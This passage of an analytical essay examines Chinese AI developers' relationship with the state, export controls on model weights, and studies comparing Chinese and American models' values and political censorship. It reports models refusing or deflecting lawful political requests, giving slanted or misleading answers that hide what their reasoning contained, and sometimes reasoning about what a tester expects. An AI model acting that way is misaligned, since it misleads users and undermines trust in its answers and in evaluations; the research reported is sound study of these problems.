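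Officials influence who gets chips, although no published law rations them. According to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China. Reuters reported two months later that new datacenters with state funding had to use Chinese chips. The Financial Times also reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, but that the training runs kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

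DeepSeek was evidently able to put engineering ahead of an official preference. But a company that can't buy chips freely has a reason to stay on good terms with the Chinese officials who decide what it may buy. American export controls make chips scarcer and so add to that pressure, an unwelcome side effect for anyone who supports the controls on liberal grounds.

### What developers choose for themselves

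DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that he wanted to build AGI and was in no hurry to make money from it. He thought Chinese companies had spent too long turning other people's inventions into products and should contribute some of their own. He intended to keep releasing models openly, partly because it attracts talented people and earns respect. He said his main problem was access to chips, not money.

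These are a researcher's ambitions, with some national pride, and they resemble what the founders of American labs say. We can infer almost nothing about Liang's politics from them. The government took a visible interest only after DeepSeek had succeeded. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi the next month.

Other developers' aims vary. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal in AI. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese developers think less about AGI timelines or self-improving AI than Americans do, and more about practical applications. Both accounts could be right, since a chief executive's long-term goal may have little to do with what most of the staff work on.

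Open weights are stronger evidence of developers' independence than interviews are, because publishing a model's weights weakens the state's control over it as well as the developer's. Publishing weights also made business sense for companies that few foreigners had heard of. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that DeepSeek's early models appealed to users because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. The companies also compete hard on price. After DeepSeek released a cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97% and Baidu made two models free. A government running these companies as one project would have had little reason to start a price war among them.

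The content rules also don't cover a lot of AI development and use. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore allow a laboratory to train a model that discusses Tiananmen frankly, or a bank to use an unfiled model to read contracts. Other laws still apply to them, and the bank's employees could get into trouble for posting the model's output about Tiananmen.

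Some rules protect users from companies. Under the 2025 standard, companies need people's consent before training on their personal information and must let users opt out of training on their chats, ideally in four clicks or fewer. Rules on AI companions require parental consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for minors, although regulators softened several other requirements before finalizing the rules, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for deepfakes, cloned voices and AI errors.

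A liberal could welcome most of this, but it protects privacy only from companies, not from the state. Under the same standard, providers are to scan what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material.

### An arm of the state, or an ordinary company?

A hedge fund funded DeepSeek, its founder chose AGI as its goal, and it went back to American chips when Chinese ones failed. That history doesn't fit an arm of the state, where officials would set the goals and choose the products. An Alibaba engineer reported a dangerous security flaw to an American foundation before the company told the Chinese government, as a security researcher anywhere might do.

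The view that these are ordinary companies under content rules fits their daily work much better, but it fails when the state badly wants something. In 2018 regulators shut down a ByteDance joke app. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for a product at odds with socialist core values and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In 2020 Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he founded. It would have been the largest share sale up to that time. Neither man took the government to court. Chinese companies can sue officials over some decisions, and sometimes win, but the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in areas such as defence and diplomacy.

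Anthropic publicly refused to allow the Pentagon some uses of Claude, but no Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly refused work for the police or the army. Some may have refused privately, or avoided a contract by asking too high a price. A company might also be able to refuse without being punished because the state has other suppliers. The public record therefore can't show how often Chinese developers refuse, though it suggests that they can't count on winning an open dispute.

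A Chinese developer is therefore best described as a private company with real freedom over research and business, but only as long as the state allows it. This supports Anthropic's claim that political systems shape the rules for AI. Clark's stronger claim is partly right about chatbots offered to the Chinese public, since developers must train them to meet political standards. His claim has less support for AI that reads contracts or designs proteins, because those standards barely apply to it.

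### Would control tighten as models improve?

So far Beijing has let its companies give away their best models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that officials evidently considered the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 (from Z.ai) or Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win China some goodwill. Xi praised open source at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. But The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech. The article suggests that limits may now be necessary.

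That month, regulators were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting transfers of model weights and training data abroad, according to the Trivium China Podcast. The result was MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an October announcement by the commerce and science ministries that proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministries took comments on the list until November 15, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once. They must register even if the only change is that a foreigner gains control of the technology's owner, so a founder can't sell to an American buyer without registering.

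The proposal restricts open models less than it might have, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* called the controls "not the end of open weight". Technology that is already public is exempt. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) explains that companies wanting to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence, and that foreigners could still use restricted models through an app or API. Companies would need a licence to install such a model on a customer's machines abroad. The ministries would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws.

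The export controls do, however, give the state some influence that it can expand later. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that officials had consulted the main companies beforehand and would remove outdated technologies from the list as the field advances. If they also add new ones, the controls will always cover the most capable systems. Once the list is in force, the ministries could also stop granting licences automatically, without waiting for an AI law.

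Safety gives Chinese officials a reason to restrict the release of AI models. The preface to the September framework says that AI has begun to improve itself and raises the possibility that its speed and direction could escape human control. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may set different rules for open models depending on their level of risk. Z.ai has already released GLM-5.3 in stages. American officials worry about the same dangers, and a rule against publishing a model that can hack into hospitals would not be illiberal in either country.

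Chinese agencies that could tighten control over AI developers for safety could use the same powers for political ends, and no court or opposition party could limit them to safety. The state is likely to tighten control if models become much better at hacking or military work, because it would then have more to lose from a leak and more to gain from having the model first. A Chinese developer at the frontier would therefore probably have less freedom than DeepSeek had in 2023, when few officials had noticed it.

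## Do Chinese models express Western values?

Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold core socialist values, but a chatbot can obey that law when discussing Taiwan and the Party and still give advice about marriage or work that would sound ordinary in California. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks Chinese models do roughly this. In an April 2025 newspaper column, he argued that they "think like Westerners". The column is excerpted in *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

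His two main reasons were that developers train all the leading models mostly on Western text and that DeepSeek had very probably distilled OpenAI's models. He made an exception for questions that touch directly on Chinese politics, such as Taiwan, but thought censoring a few of those would change little. He expected that China's whole service sector, the government and the CCP might eventually run on Western ways of thinking.

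Cowen's claim is partly about how models reason. He wrote that their standards for what wins an argument come from a tradition that began with ancient Greece and the Judeo-Christian heritage. A model will play a Buddhist if asked, but he considered that Western too, because doing so treats religion as one option among many. It is hard to see what model behavior would count as evidence against this view.

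The other part of the claim is that DeepSeek has the same broad ideology as American models. Researchers can test this by asking models and people the same questions.

### Twenty models take two surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. It gave two surveys that thousands of people had already answered to ten American models and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5.

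The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements covering six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One statement, for example, is that children should learn loyalty to their country. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

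The researchers took 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Each question asks how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The actions include divorce, homosexuality, abortion, bribery, parents beating their children and the death penalty. For these questions, the researchers had answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants.

Each model took each survey in English and in Chinese. In each language, the researchers told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or said nothing about nationality. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times and averaged the answers.

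The researchers used cosine similarity to compare a model with a person. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so they first measured each rating relative to that respondent's average. They then treated each respondent's ratings as an arrow, with one coordinate per question, and took the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is 1 if two respondents have the same pattern of likes and dislikes, 0 if their patterns are unrelated, and -1 if they are opposite.

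In this invented example with three questions, a positive number means that the respondent finds the action more justifiable than the average of the three actions.

| | Divorce | Death penalty | Bribery | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.8 | 0.4 | -1.2 | |
| Americans | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0.76 |

Multiplying the model's number by the Americans' number for each question and adding up the results gives 0.8 + 0 + 1.2 = 2.0. The American figure is that sum divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths, about 1.50 × 1.41 = 2.12, which gives 0.94. The Chinese figure is 1.6 divided by 2.12, or 0.76. The model is closer to the Americans but still fairly close to the Chinese, because everyone in the example condemns bribery.

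In the real data, all the models answered more like Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, a model's similarity to Chinese participants was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to American ones. This gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, so a model's origin made little difference (the interaction between participant nationality and model origin was 0.03). On the moral questionnaire the gap was smaller, about 0.18, and there was no sign that it depended on a model's origin.

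Much of the World Values Survey result comes from a few questions. The models and the American participants found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and beating children and claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from care, or concern about harm to others, which the models and the American participants rated much higher than the Chinese participants did.

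The World Values Survey result deserves more weight because the moral questionnaire doesn't distinguish well between Chinese and American respondents. The average Chinese answer to the questionnaire was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, though the models leaned towards the Americans much more strongly than the average Chinese answer did.

The study compares the models with only two countries, so it can't show that they are especially American; their answers might be even closer to those of Swedes. The 19 questions also cover little of what "liberal" means here, apart from a few that bear on equal rights, such as the one on homosexuality. Haslett and colleagues chose these questions partly because others, including some on political regimes, had no Chinese answers to compare with. The study therefore leaves out the subject on which China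 and the United States differ most. The CCP can tolerate a chatbot that approves of divorce much more easily than one that approves of opposition parties.

### The language of the question

Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity moved the models slightly towards Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey questions, asking in a participant's language raised a model's similarity to that participant by 0.042, and assigning the model the participant's nationality raised it by 0.038. Having a developer from the participant's country raised it by only 0.008. All three effects are small compared with 0.30, but the effect of language was about five times that of the developer's nationality.

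*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a draft paper by the political scientists Han and Liu, reaches a similar conclusion with far more questions. They put 260 World Values Survey questions to two American models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3. They asked each question 300 times in English and 300 times in Chinese, then compared the whole spread of answers. On most questions, a model answered much the same way in both languages, but on some its answers differed considerably. Overall, the answers grouped by language more than by model. DeepSeek in English, for example, tended to resemble GPT in English more than DeepSeek in Chinese.

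Han and Liu posed their questions in both simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan. The models gave very similar answers in both. If mainland propaganda were the main reason that models answer differently in Chinese, one might expect their answers to differ more between the two scripts. The similarity is consistent with a general influence from Chinese-language culture, though models may also apply what they learned in one script to the other. Han and Liu also had to leave some sensitive questions out of the simplified version because the original survey had not asked them on the mainland.

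The models' answers varied most on whether choosing leaders in free elections is an essential part of democracy, and least on a factual question about what Amnesty International does.

The language of a question still affects newer models' answers. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested current systems, including Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, for the evaluation company Vals AI. On political questions about China, most models gave answers more favourable to Beijing in simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Models may use the language to infer who is asking. Telling them they were working for a company in the United States generally made their answers less favourable to Beijing.

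This weakens Cowen's prediction about China's civil servants and service workers. They will mostly use AI in Chinese, so tests in English overstate how Western the answers they get will be. The difference between languages is slight on private morality but can be large on politics.

### Leaders and dissidents

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking the missing questions about government. For the leader of each of 197 countries, they asked eight models 39 questions adapted from opinion polls, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. They turned the answers into a score from -1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and grouped the leaders by whether they governed a democracy or an authoritarian state.

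The table gives the average score for democratic leaders minus the average for authoritarian ones. It leaves out Claude and Grok, which refused too often for their scores to mean much.

| Model | Developer's country | Margin in English | Margin in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
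| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, the two Chinese models preferred democratic leaders slightly more than the three American models did. In Mandarin, DeepSeek's preference shrank by about three quarters. But the French model's preference shrank even more, so such a drop can occur without a Chinese developer or Chinese regulation. Training on Mandarin text, which censorship has shaped for decades, may be enough to cause it.

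These margins are small on a scale two points wide, and they are indirect evidence of how the models view democracy. A model might rate a leader highly because the leader's country is rich and peaceful, and many such countries are democracies.

The same researchers asked the models to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities, using prompts that didn't mention politics. When DeepSeek answered in English, 33% of the political figures it named were authoritarian, the lowest share of the eight models. In Mandarin its share was 43%, close to the average for all eight.

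A larger study of political figures, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), suggests the opposite. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested 19 models, four of them Chinese, on 3,991 figures in up to six languages. They asked each model simply to tell them about a person, for example Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. They did not ask for the model's opinion directly because answers to such questions change with small changes in wording.

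The descriptions differed by where the developer was based as well as by language. Western models wrote more warmly about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Chinese models wrote less favourably about critics of China. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The people the American models treated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models treated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

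That last comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to either. Each model also graded its own writing, so some of the difference could come from how models grade. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*), but he was concerned that they could still matter because so many people will use these models.

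Buyl and colleagues also found clear differences between models from the same country. Alibaba's model was more favourable than Baidu's towards people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's was more favourable towards advocates of central planning. The researchers suspected that Baidu had built its model for the Chinese market and that Alibaba wanted to compete abroad. Among the American models, Google's and xAI's differed about as much, with Google's more favourable towards progressive figures and xAI's towards nationalist ones.

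These results don't contradict those of Haslett and colleagues, who asked mostly about private conduct. A model can approve of divorce and still describe a Hong Kong democrat coldly. This pattern resembles Cowen's exception for Chinese politics, but the exception looks larger than he thought, because it includes subjects that aren't Chinese domestic matters, such as Soviet and North Korean leaders and whether elections are essential to democracy. Under the definition of liberal values used here, some of the subjects in the exception are among the most important.

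### Can a questionnaire reveal a model's values?

Researchers who give a chatbot a personality test can easily mistake its politeness for cultural values. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) asked DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how much they resembled the people in 40 short portraits, such as a man who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do. All three gave their highest ratings to portraits of people who cared about others or about justice. DeepSeek gave lower ratings than the other two to portraits of people who valued power and achievement, which Segerer linked to collectivism in Chinese culture.

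DeepSeek's own explanations suggest that some differences between models could simply come from companies' decisions about how their chatbots should describe themselves. Asked about someone who wants to impress others, DeepSeek replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied having a personal desire to impress, but it reasoned that its developers and users judge its performance, and answered "a little like me". Smith School of Business' *the culture clash with AI bots*, which compared models from February 2025, found that the ones most concerned with following rules came from three different countries: China's DeepSeek, America's Claude and France's Mistral.

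Refusals are another problem. The main World Values Survey analysis by Haslett and colleagues excluded five of the 20 models because they refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, all 20 times. Three were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5). Assigning the models a nationality raised the number included from 15 to 17, and the pattern held. But a model that has been told it is Chinese may be predicting how a Chinese person would answer. Declining to judge abortion may also reflect a value about what a chatbot should have opinions on, which a similarity score can't capture.

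The answer format also affects the results. The models in that study had to reply with a single number. When Ozerov made models answer yes or no instead of writing freely, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which response the tester expected. A model could therefore score as Western partly because it recognises a Western questionnaire and gives the usual answer.

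Even a sincere answer, if a model can give one, might not predict what the model does when given work. A model that rates homosexuality as fully justifiable could still help a landlord screen out gay tenants if the request were worded as a scoring problem. Researchers would have to give it the task to find out. Ozerov has some evidence that models behave differently when working than when chatting. When Vals AI ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, the models typically refused less and agreed with official positions less often than they did as ordinary chatbots.

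The surveys are still useful as evidence against the simplest fear about Chinese models, that developers have given them a CCP worldview that affects everything they write. Such a worldview should appear in answers about divorce and child-rearing, whatever the format, and it doesn't.

### Would the Western tilt last if China led?

The evidence above comes from Chinese models built while American ones were ahead. A Chinese company at the frontier would no longer have a better American model to learn from. Whether its models would keep their Western habits depends on where those habits came from, and outsiders can only guess, because the companies don't publish their training data. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the habits come from English-language text, distillation and the way developers train models to be harmless.

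English text is the most durable of the three. About half the text on the web is in English, including much of the science and computer code, and a Chinese company in the lead would have no reason to stop using it. The company might rely on English text less as models generate more of their own training data.

Distillation would stop bringing in anything new, but its effects could last for years. Companies often train new models on the output of their own older ones, so habits that came from GPT or Claude could pass from one Chinese model to the next. Chinese models could also pick up these habits from the large amount of text on the web that American chatbots wrote. Over several generations of models, the habits would probably fade, or change as Chinese developers corrected whatever they or their regulators disliked.

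Harmlessness training is the easiest to change, because a developer chooses what counts as harm. American researchers popularised the rule that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, and concern about harm is very close to "care" in the moral questionnaire. A Chinese company could keep the rule and define harm differently. If Beijing wanted chatbots to encourage young people to marry and have children, for example, it could add that to the standard models already have to meet, and companies would train their models to comply. A company that wanted customers in Europe or Brazil would have a reason not to change its overseas models, so its models might express different values at home and abroad.

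The Western tilt may not be inevitable. According to Haslett and colleagues, an older study by Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two early Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist values, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist ones. Perhaps Chinese models became more Western as their developers copied more from American ones. If so, they could also become less Western. But the older study used a different method and compared the models with only 30 people, all Chinese students, so the change may not be real.

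Researchers could test whether distillation makes Chinese models answer surveys like Americans by training two copies of a Chinese model, one with American models' output and one without, and giving both the same surveys. It would be easier to repeat the surveys on each new generation of Chinese models. If the models' answers stay just as close to those of American respondents while their developers rely less on American systems, distillation was probably not the main cause.

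Until somebody does this, the most reasonable guess is that models would keep giving liberal answers about private life for at least a few model generations after the United States lost its lead, since they would still be trained on English text and the CCP has little to fear from most of these answers. Liberal answers about elections, courts and the press are less likely to last. They already vary more with language, and the state has a strong interest in them and the power to make developers change them.

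## How are Chinese models censored, and do Western models differ?

Surveys of private morality leave out the subjects that Chinese regulators care about most. In a February 2026 study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions concerned events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question 100 times in Chinese.

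| Model | Refused to answer |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% |
| Three GPT and two Llama 2 models (United States) | 0% to 2.8% |

When the Chinese models did answer, they generally wrote less. Between 8% and 22% of their responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, so the gap in accuracy was much smaller than the gap in refusals. One answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That could be an ordinary error by a model trained on very little text about Liu.

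Gaps in the censored Chinese text that models learn from could cause all this without any effort by the developer, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they were, asking in English should solve most of the problem, because English text contains plenty about Liu Xiaobo. Models refused only somewhat less often in English, and this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 milder topics, which suggests that they were not simply worse or more timid in general.

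This points to deliberate training or filtering, though Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved regulation caused it. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming Chinese model, was released before the 2023 rules on generative AI took effect, but its developers were academic researchers, who may have had other priorities. More direct evidence comes from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which credits companies with getting better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content in an account of a 2025 enforcement campaign that Pan and Xu quote.

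### Newer models

Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023, which makes them old by AI standards. In July 2026, Quelle, Bright and colleagues' *InfoOps Bench* tested much newer models by asking them, in English, to write social media posts. Fifty requests were for posts stating uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Another 50 were for posts making well-supported claims that Beijing dislikes, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table shows the share of requests for which each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

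| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial | Critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96% | 98% |

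Censorship did not fade as Chinese models improved. Some of it happens outside the models. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3 before the model could answer.

GLM 5.2 wrote nearly all the critical posts, even though its developer, Z.ai, works under the same laws as DeepSeek. The political rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company may be able to offer foreigners a model that is uncensored in English. If so, DeepSeek and Moonshot restrict their models abroad more than the law requires, perhaps because it is safer or because maintaining two versions costs more.

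### Organisers and critics

In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan (of the study above) and Margaret Roberts published an influential study of Chinese censorship. They collected social media posts before censors could reach them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials often survived, but censors were much more likely to delete posts that could bring people together for collective action, even when those people supported the government.

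A dictatorship has a good reason to behave this way. Someone who is angry with the government will usually stay at home if nobody else seems likely to protest. A complaint about a corrupt mayor does little to change that, and it gives the mayor's superiors useful information. An announcement that thousands will gather on Saturday makes people more likely to join, because each reader learns that others may come. A crowd that gathers to praise the government can also turn against it later, or discover that it can organise without the Party.

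*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten AI models draw the same distinction. Four came from American companies and four from Chinese ones: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. The requests varied in three ways: whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place; whether they asked for help expressing an opinion or organising other people; and whether they supported or opposed the government. Versions for different countries differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so any difference in a model's response had to come from those names.

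The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, provided a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels.

Averaged over all three settings, their refusals depended on the other two conditions as follows.

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising people |
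|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27 percentage points, while asking for help opposing the government raised them by 15. The models therefore refused to help organise supporters of the government more often than they refused to help write criticism of it, much as King, Pan and Roberts would have predicted. Asking for help organising something non-political raised refusals by only eight points, so a general tendency to refuse organising requests can't explain most of the 27-point increase.

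But the models also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government, while human censors have let a lot of such criticism through. The models could tell criticism from calls to mobilise. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three models that completed the task correctly recognised 95% of the criticism as involving no mobilisation. Their developers may just be cautious, because a company risks serious trouble if its chatbot helps write an attack on the Party, and much less if it refuses too often, although the 2025 standard does limit needless refusals. This makes the models stricter than human censors in one respect, and it may also deprive officials of complaints they would have found useful.

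Asking in Chinese changed the form of the censorship. The effect of organising was about the same, at 29 points, but the effect of naming China fell from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected more, for instance by recommending official channels or qualifying their help until it was useless. They did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, which counting only outright refusals would miss.

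Liu and colleagues warn that these results don't prove that Chinese law is the cause. Developers in different countries also differ in their training text, methods and customers, and an experiment on finished models can't separate these effects. The strong evidence covers only politics in China, and the researchers failed to show that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. On a different set of requests, such as for help rigging elections, the Chinese models seemed 18 points more selective about politics than the American ones. But randomly shuffling the nationality labels produced a gap at least that large 24% of the time, and the gap vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

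### Slanted answers

Users are less likely to notice that a fluent answer leaves out the important part than to notice a refusal, which at least shows them that something is missing, so they can look elsewhere. According to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by the press-freedom group RSF, DeepSeek refused more questions than Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen but did so openly, while the other two gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. Qwen called reports of camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation".

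DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer omits things that appeared in the reasoning. In early 2025 Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of material that Chinese authorities had censored. It returned an error or a blank for only 12 of them. For another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the answer contained none. Some of those 72 answers may have been stock apologies, which Pan and Xu would have counted as refusals. That difference in counting would help explain why Pan and Xu report a much higher refusal rate for DeepSeek, as would their more sensitive questions.

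Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, to see what answer the reasoning would lead to. R1's answers used words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "participation" less often than V3's, and words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often. The researchers linked the second group to the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. This is weaker evidence than the missing topics, because two models can differ in style and "innovation" is also common in corporate brochures.

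Researchers have also tried to find out what instructions a model has absorbed. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which the tester wrote the first line of Qwen3's reasoning, referring to what its training had taught it to say about China, and let the model continue. Asked in English about China's international reputation, Qwen3 listed rules for itself, including keeping the answer "positive and constructive" and avoiding any criticism. When the tester replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules called for neutrality.

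The tester's opening line implied that such instructions existed, and language models readily invent text to fit a prompt, so this list is weaker evidence than a leaked document would be. The contrast between countries is more convincing because the tester used the same opening line for each and only China got special treatment.

The best evidence that slanted answers are replacing refusals comes from models that describe images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine such models politically sensitive photographs or, in some tests, named the subject in words instead. They counted an answer as slanted if it advanced the Chinese government's account, as when a model called the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 a military parade. Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

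| Model | Refused | Gave a slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Some of this large rise may be due to differences between the models in length of answer, size and design. The newest model's answers were about four times as long as the oldest's, which left more room for a slanted sentence. An AI judge labelled the answers, and even human experts often disagreed about what counted as slanted. When the judge and the experts differed, the judge usually missed slant that the experts saw, so the true rates may be higher.

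Refusals persist in some models. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen massacre, while the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the newest Chinese models still refused most requests about China outright, at least in English. Alibaba seems to have added slanted answers while keeping refusals, and it is too early to say that slant is replacing refusal across the industry.

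Chinese models sometimes answer more freely in Chinese than in English. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* reports that Qwen discussed China's management of public opinion more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status and found that DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, suspects that DeepSeek tuned its English answers for foreign propaganda. But Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, so a simpler explanation may be that the model tailored its answers to a Taiwanese reader.

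### What Western models do

Chinese propaganda also gets into American models, although Chinese officials have no authority over the companies that make them. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this happens in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected news articles that the Party's Publicity Department had scripted and articles from an app for studying Xi Jinping's thought. Then they searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models.

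About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites copy the text. A developer that excluded every official site would therefore still collect most of it. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that they were trained on it.

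To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model that had seen little Chinese text, on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves mattered.

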